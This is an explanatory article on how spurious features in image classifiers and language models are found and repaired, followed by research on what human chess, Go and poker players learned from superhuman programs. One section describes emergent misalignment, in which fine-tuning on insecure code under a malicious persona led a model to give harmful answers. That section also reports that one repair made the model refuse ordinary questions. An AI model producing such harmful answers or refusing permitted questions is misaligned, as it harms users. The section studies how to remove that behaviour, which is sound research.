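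The benchmark is more useful for choosing between methods. The researchers tested explanations on drum recordings where they knew which beats the network had to count. A method called SHAP did best when they judged explanations by deleting the highlighted pieces, but worst when they compared the explanations with the true positions of the beats, so without those positions they would have chosen the wrong method.

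A planted flaw can also be too easy to find. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial signals often stand out, so a method that merely highlights whatever stands out will score well. A cough is short and sudden, so it is more like a tag than a blur. A faint hum throughout every happy recording would be a harder test, because silencing a few tenths of a second would leave the hum in the rest of the recording.

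## How is a model corrected once a spurious feature is found?

Developers have to stop the model's output from depending on the spurious feature while preserving what the model has learned about the task. In the readable pneumonia model, they could redraw the curve for asthma. A neural network has no such curve, so its developers have to change the training data, the objective that training minimises, or the trained network itself.

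### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to delete every training picture that contains the artefact (an unintended mark such as a watermark) and train the model again. Anders and colleagues object that this also discards whatever else the model could learn from those pictures. In the otter example, 360 of the 800 training photographs show otters with a watermark, and 8 show beavers with one. Deleting them would leave 40 photographs of otters and 392 of beavers.

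Developers can keep the pictures by painting out the mark. But an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels underneath, and if most of the retouched patches are on otters, the network can learn to rely on the retouching instead. Adding the artefact to the other class is easier. If the developer pastes the watermark onto 352 more beavers, 360 pictures in each class have it, and a rule that uses only the watermark is right half the time. This works well for a mark that someone can cut out of one picture and blend into another, but it is harder for a feature like an object's size.

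A third option is to add counterexamples, here otters without the watermark and beavers with it. If people can't collect enough of them, a program can generate them. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and others introduced in 2023, changes each training picture just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, using an image generator to keep the result realistic. An expert then checks the new picture. If the classifier's answer went from "otter" to "beaver" because the watermark disappeared, the expert still sees an otter, and CFKD adds the picture to the training data with the label "otter". If the animal has changed, the picture isn't needed.

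The expert only has to recognise otters and doesn't need to know that watermarks are the problem. The method can also work when the training data contain no unmarked otters.

### Changing the objective

Instead of changing the pictures, developers can penalise the network for being sensitive to the wrong part of them. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) did this by adding a second term to the usual measure of error. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, the objective is:

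*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)²

The first term is the ordinary classification error. For picture *n*, *y*ₙₖ is 1 if *k* is the right class and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to class *k*. In the second term, *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if a person marked pixel *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the network's probabilities respond to that pixel, so the second term penalizes sensitivity to marked pixels only, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

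We can see the effect by applying the penalty directly to the one-line otter classifier's score. Its watermark weight of 2.9 adds a penalty of λ × 2.9² = 8.41λ, while its tail weight adds none. Halving the watermark weight would remove three quarters of the penalty. Training keeps shrinking that weight until a further cut would increase the classification error by more than it reduces the penalty.

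A small penalty doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the feature. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that a network can be altered to give arbitrary attributions without changing its predictions. They conclude that penalizing explanations isn't guaranteed to correct which features the network uses. Developers still have to test the repaired network by editing the feature, for example by pasting the watermark onto images of beavers.

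In explanatory interactive learning, a person reviews the network's explanations for its predictions during training and corrects any that highlight the wrong thing. The correction can be a penalty like the one above, or extra copies of the picture with the irrelevant part replaced by noise. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations*. Their network detected disease in samples of sugar beet leaves, but it relied partly on the nutrient medium around the tissue. Plant scientists saw this in the heatmaps, and training with their feedback shifted the network's focus to the leaf.

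Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training pictures into groups, such as marked and unmarked otters, and gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst. It uses no explanations. The method can fail if a large network memorises the few unmarked otters, so it also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights.

### Changing the trained network

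Training a large network again can be expensive. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), the repair that Anders and colleagues developed, starts from the finished network and a concept vector for the artefact. The researchers compute the vector *v*, which has length 1, from the activations of pictures with and without the artefact. One version, P-ClArC, inserts a new layer that replaces each activation *a* with:

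*h*(*a*) = *a* − (*v*·*a* − *v*·*z*) *v*

Here *z* is the average activation of pictures without the artefact. The new layer moves every activation along *v* until it contains as much of the artefact as an average clean picture, without changing it in any other direction. A variant, A-ClArC, moves the activations to the level of an average picture with the artefact. The later layers then need more training, because they would otherwise put every picture in the class associated with the artefact.

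Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), an activation *a* is (5, 5), and *v*·*z* is 2. Then *v*·*a* is 7, and the new layer subtracts (7 − 2)*v* = (3, 4), leaving (2, 1). This is harmless if the network uses no other information in the direction of *v*. But if the second number mainly represented the animal's tail, the correction reduces it from 5 to 1. P-ClArC therefore assumes that the artefact's direction is at right angles to the directions of useful features. It also applies the same correction to every class, although a feature that is spurious for one class may be good evidence for another.

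RR-ClArC, a later version by Dreyer and others, adds the penalty λ(∇*f*(*a*)·*v*)² to the training error, where *v* is the concept vector and ∇*f*(*a*) measures how the network's output *f* responds to small changes in the activations *a*. This is close to Ross's penalty, but it applies to a direction in the activations instead of a region of the picture, so it can cover a colour cast, which no one could outline. Developers can also switch it off for particular classes.

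Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, is based on the idea that a biased network has often learned the right features too but gives them too little weight. Developers freeze every layer except the last and retrain that one on a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. This is quick, but the number of pictures in the rarest group limits the size of the set.

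*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person chooses which of a model's internal features to remove. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a language model's activations into features and calculated which features most affected a classifier's answers. A person then looked at the text that activated each of these features and switched off the features that were irrelevant to the task. In their test, the classifier had to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but all the nurses in its training data were women and all the professors were men. After the researchers removed the gender features and briefly retrained the classifier, it did about as well on balanced data as one trained on balanced data from the start. SHIFT needs no counterexamples, but people must be able to name the features correctly, which is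 difficult when profession and gender always occur together.

### A watermark on smiling faces

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting a model. In one test, the model had to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling. They put a watermark on every photograph and made it bold on 250 of the 500 unsmiling faces but on only 10 of the 500 smiling ones. A rule based only on whether the watermark was bold would be right for 74% of these photographs.

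In a companion dataset, where bold watermarks were correlated with smiles instead, heatmaps exposed the flaw by highlighting the watermark. They also showed that the network ignored the mouth entirely in some pictures. The image generator gave further evidence when it made one picture's watermark bolder, and left the mouth unchanged, to change the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling".

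The researchers calculated the network's accuracy separately for each combination of smiling or unsmiling faces and bold or faint watermarks. The average over these four groups shows how well the network performs when the watermark no longer indicates the answer. They then repaired the network with CFKD.

| | Ordinary pictures | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
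| After CFKD | between 84.5% and 88.7% | 86.6% | 84.4% |

Because no group is below 84.4% and the average is only 2.2 points higher, the figure for ordinary pictures, which mix the groups in their original proportions, must fall within the range given. The repair therefore helped on ordinary pictures too, probably because the generated faces gave the network more to learn from. The figure before the repair comes from only 200 pictures, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

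Repairing a model can lower its score on the original test. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed misleading words from their discussion posts, the classifier did worse on that test but better on web pages. A developer who accepts only repairs that maintain the original test score would have rejected this one.

### How the repairs compare

The nine datasets in Delzer and Bender's study include faces, microscope images of tissue and simple drawings of squares. Most have only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and only ten in their rarest groups. The researchers chose these sizes because medical data are often this scarce. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups, first as a mean of all nine datasets and then for two of them. In the hair dataset, the network had to recognise blond hair but relied on the person's gender. In the tissue dataset, it had to recognise cancer but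 relied on a colour cast that differed between two hospitals.

| Repair | What it needs | Nine datasets | Hair | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 76.2% | 75.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Labels for the flaw on a balanced set | 68.8% | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Labels for the flaw on every picture | 71.3% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | Labels for the flaw on some pictures | 75.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
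| RR-ClArC | Labels for the flaw on some pictures | 78.9% | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| CFKD | An expert and an image generator | 84.1% | 87.2% | 75.4% |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets. On the tissue images in the table, it did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why because they could not judge whether the generated tissue was realistic.

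The ranking is less secure than it looks, because Bender is one of CFKD's developers and the expert in the study was a second network trained on balanced data. This network judged four generated pictures for each original. CFKD does not require people to know the flaw in advance, but a human expert would have to make 4,000 such judgements for a dataset of 1,000 pictures, whereas labelling the watermark in the originals would take 1,000.

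Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend using pictures that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender took them from the training set to give every method the same data. They usually used 32 pictures, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, which left little error to learn from. On images of ovarian follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures, last-layer retraining raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

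The researchers also repaired only one network per dataset, all with the same architecture, and had very little data for choosing each method's settings. On most datasets, the validation set contained only two pictures from each rare group, so a network could look repaired because it got two pictures right by chance. This mattered most for RR-ClArC, which has many settings and is sensitive to small changes in them. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but CFKD's lead on the hair dataset is much larger.

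### Finding labels for the flaw

Four of the five repairs require someone to label which pictures contain the spurious feature. To produce these labels, the study mainly used SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by similarity. It worked reliably only for the squares, where the spurious feature was a bright or dark background. On one set of faces, SpRAy marked 30 unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only 6 of them did. For gender, it produced no usable labels and instead sorted the faces by background colour, perhaps because that was also linked to the answer. In one set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar that the researchers hadn't known to be a cue.

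People also had to draw most of the groups by hand on a map of the results, because automatic grouping almost never worked. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the flaw could have drawn the same groups.

Poor labels can make a repair harmful. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% before the repair to 79.8% when it used correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used SpRAy's labels. Developers also use the labels to check whether a repair has worked, so poor labels can mislead them about the result.

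### Finding a spurious direction in the weights

A flaw in a language model can be even harder to label, because it may be a tone or attitude that runs through all the training text. Developers often adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and others found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment.

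Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to a spurious correlation. The training examples came from prompts that asked for code by a malicious author who hides the code's weaknesses, so the task always appeared with a malicious persona. When Betley and others presented the same code as teaching material, the harmful answers did not appear.

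The method looks for the persona in Δ*W*, the change that fine-tuning makes to a table of weights. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits Δ*W* into simple pieces ordered by size. Each piece responds to one direction *v* in the layer's input and adds to one direction *u* in its output. According to the paper's theorem, the largest piece approximates the persona under three assumptions about how each training example pushes the weights:

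- The persona part of the push always has the same directions, *u*ₛ and *v*ₛ. Only its strength varies, with an average of *s*.
- The task part has an average of size *m*, spread about evenly over *r* different directions, plus random variation that averages out. This should hold for a task with many subtopics.
- The persona's push is much stronger than the task's, so *s* is much larger than *m*, and it also exceeds the random variation that remains after averaging. The reason given is that the original model did not expect the persona to accompany the task, so it has more to learn about it.

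The theorem then states, for *N* training examples:

|*u*·*u*ₛ| |*v*·*v*ₛ| ≥ 1 − 2*m*/(*s*√*r*) − (a term that shrinks like 1/√*N*)

The left side is 1 if the method finds the persona's directions exactly. If *s* is four times *m* and the task has 25 directions, the left side is at least 0.9 in a large dataset. If *s* equals *m* and the task has only four directions, the lower bound is 0, so the result guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that Δ*W* is a sum of separate pushes, although in training each push depends on the ones before it.

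The method finds the strongest consistent direction, whether or not it is spurious. For a narrow task, that direction might represent the task itself. The search needs no labels, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise people to inspect the direction before removing it, so someone still has to judge whether it should be removed.

The repair method, GRASP, discards the first fine-tuned model and retrains from the original. At every step, it subtracts the part of the weight change that lies along the suspect piece. The model can still use whatever it already represented there, but fine-tuning can't add to it. The table shows the results for insecure code, including a comparison method that finds the direction from labelled answers. A pass is one run through the training data. The task score is the share of vulnerable code on new programming prompts, so a higher score means the model learned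 more of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, one pass | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

If the largest piece had represented the task, blocking it should have sharply lowered the task score. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, most of it written with a right-wing slant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to only 0.397. The paper also reports that GRASP improved the financial advice, which scored 0.99 out of 5 instead of 0.77. But the model had scored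 1.69 before fine-tuning, so GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

### Removing too much, or too little

GRASP leaves the suspect direction in place because the original model may need it. An experiment on a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice supports this choice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 2.7% of general questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reduced this to 0.3% by erasing the direction from the activations each time the model answered, but the model then refused 65 of 800 general questions. Its score for following the taught style on medical questions also fell, from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% and left the style score at 2.28.

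A repair can also be too narrow. In the insecure-code experiment, blocking the labelled direction worked for one pass through the data, but many of the misaligned answers came back during the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to represent the persona in other directions. Training still rewarded the persona, and the repair had blocked only one way of learning it.

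A repair can shift a network from one spurious feature to another. If half of the otter pictures also show a river bank and the developer pastes the watermark onto the beavers, the river bank becomes the easiest remaining clue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested repairs on pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and an extra object beside the car. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. Each dataset in Delzer and Bender's comparison had a single intended flaw, and they measured the repairs against that flaw alone, so a network that had switched from the colour cast to the black bar could have passed as repaired.

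## What have chess, Go and backgammon players learned from stronger programs?

Developers can repair an image classifier because people can tell when it mislabels an otter. In chess, Go and backgammon, the strongest programs play better than any human, so the players need correcting instead. Most players learn without an explanation of how a program works, by studying its moves and, with newer tools, its rating of each alternative. Any attempt to teach people by explaining a program has to be compared with what they learn from the moves and ratings alone.

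### Backgammon openings and perfect endgames

Backgammon experts changed some of their openings in the 1990s because of TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained on games against itself. With an opening roll such as 2-1 or 4-1, experts commonly used the 1 to put a single piece on an important point, where the opponent could hit it. If it survived, the player could secure the point on the next turn. TD-Gammon rated it better to separate the two pieces furthest back. Players could test the two moves by playing on from each position many times with random dice and comparing the average results. TD-Gammon's move did better in these tests, and most strong players adopted it.

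They could do so without knowing why it was better, because the same few opening rolls recur and a player can memorise a move for each. Chess endgames are much harder to learn this way. An endgame database lists the outcome of every possible position with a few given pieces. A computer works out these outcomes backward from the final positions. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson's database for two bishops against a knight overturned a nineteenth-century belief that the side with the knight could often draw. The side with the bishops nearly always wins, but it can take as many as 66 moves.

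Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, wanted to know whether experts could turn such a list of perfect moves into rules that people could use. John Roycroft, an endgame expert, studied this database at length and still could not win reliably against its perfect defence. He could look up the right move in any position, but the database contained no explanation that he could apply to the next position.

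### Move 37

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combines neural networks with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which normally concedes too much territory along the side.

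*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects the memories of two people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that Go players thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where a colleague commenting on the game paused and then tried to work out the reason for the move. The people in the room spent the next hour or two unsure what AlphaGo was planning. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose this move. That estimate shows how unusual the move was but doesn't explain its purpose.

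Silver credits the move with winning the game, but the professional An Younggil thought that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. A single game can't settle how good one move was. It matters more that, according to Silver, players now consider such a move reasonable. They had to find the reasons themselves, which was harder because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, not its margin. It would choose an almost certain win by a point or two over a probable win by twenty, so some of its moves looked like mistakes to people counting territory.

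AlphaGo's moves surprised experts partly because experts tend to see what they already know. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) describes a chess experiment in which a familiar solution came to mind first and kept players from finding a better one, lowering their performance by about one standard deviation. In 2017, the top-ranked Go player Ke Jie lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo and said that no human had come near the truth of Go. That version did not play perfectly either, since a few months later it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by self-play.

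### Did professional Go players improve?

To measure whether professionals learned from such programs, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game and rated them with KataGo, a freely available engine (a program that plays a game and rates positions and moves). The quality of a move is:

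quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 47%, the player's move has a quality of 95. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also looked for the "novel move" in each game, the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the collection. This move should come later as the collection grows, because more sequences have already been played. After AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier, so players were departing from previously played sequences sooner.

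A regression compared the quality of novel and non-novel moves before and after the new programs, controlling for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table gives the estimated quality of each group in percentage points, relative to non-novel moves made before the programs.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

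Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points per game by KataGo's ratings. Novel moves improved nearly twice as much as ordinary ones. Before the programs, novel moves were usually worse than ordinary ones, and afterwards they were only slightly worse on average.

The study's title goes further and attributes the improvement to novelty. Each game has only one novel move, so if that is one of 60 moves, novel moves account for only 3% of the total gain. They may matter more than this, because every move after a novel one is also played in a new position, but the regression counts those later moves as ordinary. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

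### Memory or understanding?

Professionals seem to have learned more from the programs than moves to memorise. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the data, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's best line, and a player who had memorised only that line would have had no reply ready.

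The researchers tested novelty in a similar way, by adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection and dating them just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been copying long sequences from such games, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but they could still have memorised sequences for parts of the board. Go players learn standard corner sequences, and they can play one correctly in a game whose full position has never occurred. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be memorised, because it can be KataGo's second choice or another engine's first. To distinguish understanding from memory, an experimenter would need new positions in which the learned pattern looks right but is wrong.

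The measure also depends on KataGo's ratings. A player who trains with similar engines will pick up their preferences, and KataGo will rate those moves highly even where the engines share a weakness. The measure can therefore overstate how much players have improved, but not by much, because KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its ratings are usually right.

### Did players learn from the moves or from the ratings?

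Shin and colleagues treat AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of comparable programs in 2017 as one event, but the two gave players different material to study. The records of AlphaGo's match showed only its moves. The later programs could analyse any position a player entered, rate the possible moves and display a variation, which is the predicted sequence of moves and replies.

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 749,190 professional Go moves with a program's choices around the time of its public release. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) summarise an earlier version of that work in *Computers and chess masters*. They report that move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off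 about two points higher in less than two years. If seeing AlphaGo's moves had been enough to improve play, quality should have started rising in 2016.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that ratings and variations helped. Five games contain few positions to learn from, while the free engine gave players unlimited moves as well as ratings. Another version of AlphaGo also won sixty online games against professionals around New Year 2017, so more of its moves became available just before the improvement.

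In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) addressed the problem that people often cannot see how a program reaches its decisions. They concluded that Go players learned to choose moves like a program's once they could observe its ratings and expected variations, not when they saw only its moves. They also compared players who had the new engines with players who did not. According to Bilalić and colleagues, professionals with access improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

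The comparison is useful because both groups lived through the same years, so a general change in Go would have affected them all. But the soldiers may have had less time to practise. Comparing them with professionals who served before 2016 would show how much military service slows a player's progress when there is no difference in software. If the group of soldiers was small, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

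Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where the outcome is most uncertain. Openings are also the easiest part of a game to prepare with an engine, so the gains could come from better judgement, better memory or both. According to a 2023 version of the paper, younger players improved more than older ones, and players in countries with more exposure to AI improved more than those in countries with less. Younger players may have used the engines more, learned faster from the same use, or had fewer habits to give up.

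Even with ratings, players have to work out the general lesson for themselves. A variation can show that a move loses a corner six moves later, but not which feature of the position made the corner weak or where else the same danger exists.

### Why elite chess players gained less

Chess also gained a new kind of engine, based on neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the same ideas, followed in 2018. To look for the effect of these engines, Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16, an engine far stronger than any human, to rate more than 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021. The games were those of the top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65, and about half of the moves were their opponents'.

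The best players improved gradually over these decades, and the researchers found no significant effect of the neural engines. They write in their introduction that play improved in both the late 1990s and the late 2010s, but their results don't support the second improvement. In 2020 and 2021 the top players' moves got worse, perhaps because of faster games or the pandemic.

The clearest jump was among juniors, around 1999. Strong engines for home computers arrived at about the same time as the internet, which gave young players access to millions of games and to opponents everywhere, so we can't tell from the data which of these helped. Top players' accuracy also rose with the strength of the best available engine (a correlation of 0.75). This is weak evidence that the engines caused the improvement, because any two things that grow over the same 37 years will correlate.

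Bilalić and colleagues suggest that chess players had less left to learn. They compare approximate Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from game results. In chess, a player rated 200 points above the opponent scores about 76% on average, counting a draw as half a win.

| | Best human | Best program before neural networks | Best program with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2,850 | 3,050 | less than 30 points higher |
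| Go | almost 4,000 | 2,000 | above 5,000 |

The two games' ratings are not on a common scale, so they can only be compared within a row. Chess professionals had been training with superhuman engines for over a decade when AlphaZero appeared. In Go, programs improved within about a year from being useless to professionals to being too strong for them to beat.

A study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, supports this explanation with evidence from older machines. In the 1980s, players in West Germany could buy chess computers, while Soviet players had no similar access, and the West Germans improved more. The computers helped only players weaker than the machines. They offered little besides an opponent that was always available, so practice against a stronger player can help even without explanations. West German and Soviet players also differed in coaching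 and initial strength, so a simple comparison between the countries is less reliable than the comparison between players who were weaker and stronger than the computers.

The chess and Go studies also measured different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves because elite players know them by heart, while the Go researchers included the opening and found large gains there. New opening ideas from neural engines would have shown up in the chess data only if they affected moves after the tenth.

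Accuracy scores also don't always reflect a change in style. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said he had become a very different player. He sacrificed pieces more often for long-term advantages and went unbeaten for 125 games from 2018 to 2020. His accuracy in those years was high but below its peak of around 2012 and 2013. A player who steers toward difficult positions will make more errors by an engine's standard, even when the opponent makes more than they do. One champion's results can't establish that AlphaZero caused his success, but they show that a steady accuracy score doesn't rule out learning.

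### A change in Go that began before AlphaGo

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured the style of play instead of its quality. Their measure, strategic tension, is high when many parts of the board depend on each other, so that a player can't settle one fight without affecting several others.

The researchers treat each connected group of stones, and each empty area that either player might still win, as a node in a network. KataGo predicts who will own each part of the board. The researchers then add a stone at a random empty point, record how the predictions change, and repeat this many times. Two groups get a strong link if their predicted ownership tends to change together. The link is weaker if the groups are far apart, and stronger if they are close to capture because they have few adjacent empty points left.

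The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, of the table of link strengths. For example, with four groups and links of strength 1, λ₁ is 1 if the groups form two separate pairs and 3 if every group is linked to every other. To get the tension of a whole period, the researchers average λ₁ at each move across the period's games, then add up the averages for the first 200 moves.

In elite games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose significantly, and a straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643). The line is fitted to twelve averages, each covering about four years and 150 games, so single games vary far more. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level, a pattern the straight line doesn't show.

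AlphaGo can't have caused a rise that began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs based on random simulated games, such as Crazy Stone, appeared shortly before 2008. But those programs still played at amateur level, so professionals probably learned little from them. Other changes in professional Go, such as new generations of players or more games on the internet, could have started the trend. The peak after 2016 makes it plausible that AlphaGo added to the rise, but an estimate of its effect has to allow for the rise already under way.

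The researchers argue that better play can't explain the rise, because tension falls with skill. Beginners' games have more tension than random play, since their stones crowd together in fights that neither side resolves. The argument is reasonable, but a difference between beginners and masters might not predict how masters change over time.

Professionals also did not copy simple patterns in the engines' play. One group of tournament engines plays further from the previous move and closer to the edge, with less contact between opposing stones. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. The tension in their games is nevertheless closer to that in games by Leela Zero, a self-play engine, than it was before 2016. In balanced positions, professionals' error rate still rises steadily as fights accumulate, while the tournament engines' rate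 stays low. Professionals therefore seem to have learned to accept complicated positions, but not to handle them as well as programs do.

### Fewer openings

Players who learn from the same few programs may come to play alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional Go matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. This loss of diversity can occur alongside the increase in novelty.

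A new opening can reduce variety if it becomes popular enough. Diversity is commonly measured by Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of games with each opening. If players use four openings equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If an engine then makes a fifth opening popular, so that it appears in 85% of games and the other four share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 0.9 bits. Games can also share their first few moves but diverge by the tenth, which would make them novel early despite similar openings.

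Factors other than AI also reduce the variety of openings. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. New openings multiplied in the early twentieth century, and many died out during the Cold War. The recent decline in diversity accompanied a shift from playing in many small groups to playing in a few large ones. With fewer, larger groups, a popular idea can reach everyone, and a different one has fewer places to survive.

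By this measure, AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. Two moves are too few to show most of what an engine might teach, so this result does not refute the studies of longer sequences. But it makes it less likely that AI explains all of the convergence in those studies.

Go players were also dropping moves because a master criticised them long before they had strong engines. In 1996 the famous player Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of one opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins, but it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. Players who give up a move because an engine rates it two points lower do much the same. The engine evaluates moves better than a single master, and anyone can use it to check the alternatives, but in both cases players can drop the move without knowing what is wrong with it.

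### Do people pass on what an algorithm taught them?

A good idea can also disappear because people don't like using it. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with a planning game and 177 participants. Each puzzle was a network of six places connected by arrows, each worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. A participant watched the previous player's route and then had 15 seconds to enter one of eight moves.

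People tend to stop considering a route once it starts with a heavy loss. This habit was harmful in half of the 800 puzzles. For example, a route that loses 100 points and then gains 140 twice earns 180, while one that gains 20 three times earns only 60. The researchers ran two chains of eight players on every puzzle, one with humans only and one in which an algorithm took the second turn. They designed the algorithm to perform about as well as a person overall, but to accept early losses. Nobody knew whether the route they were watching came from a human.

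In the puzzles where the human habit was harmful, people who came directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the model predicted they would have without it. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and later people had none. People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human with an equally good score. They also copied human routes less when the routes had more heavy losses, so they were reacting to the kind of route, not its source.

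Markus Zijlstra, an expert quoted by Dharna and colleagues, describes the same reluctance, although a professional has much more time and more reason to learn than someone who earns a penny for every 100 points. He plays Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, and has studied Diplodocus, a program that plays a version without conversation. He copied its retreats to areas that are easy to defend, but not its opening for Germany, which leaves the country exposed unless France cooperates. He suspects the opening would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

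Poker players did adopt a risky strategy from a program. In 2017 Libratus beat leading professionals partly by overbetting, sometimes staking thousands of dollars to win a pot of one or two hundred. Experts had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. Noam Brown, who helped develop Libratus, says that overbets have since become much more popular at high stakes, and that professionals now routinely train with programs.

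That continued contact may explain why the idea survived. In the planning game, the algorithm appeared only once in the chain. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated chains with algorithms mixed in throughout, the improvement could last. Go professionals are in a similar position because they can consult an engine every day and no longer depend on the previous player to remember what was learned from it.

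## What can be read inside a game-playing network?

An engine shows players its moves, evaluations and variations, but not what led to them. Researchers have looked for the reasons inside the networks, most often in chess, where human theory has many named ideas to search for.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*).

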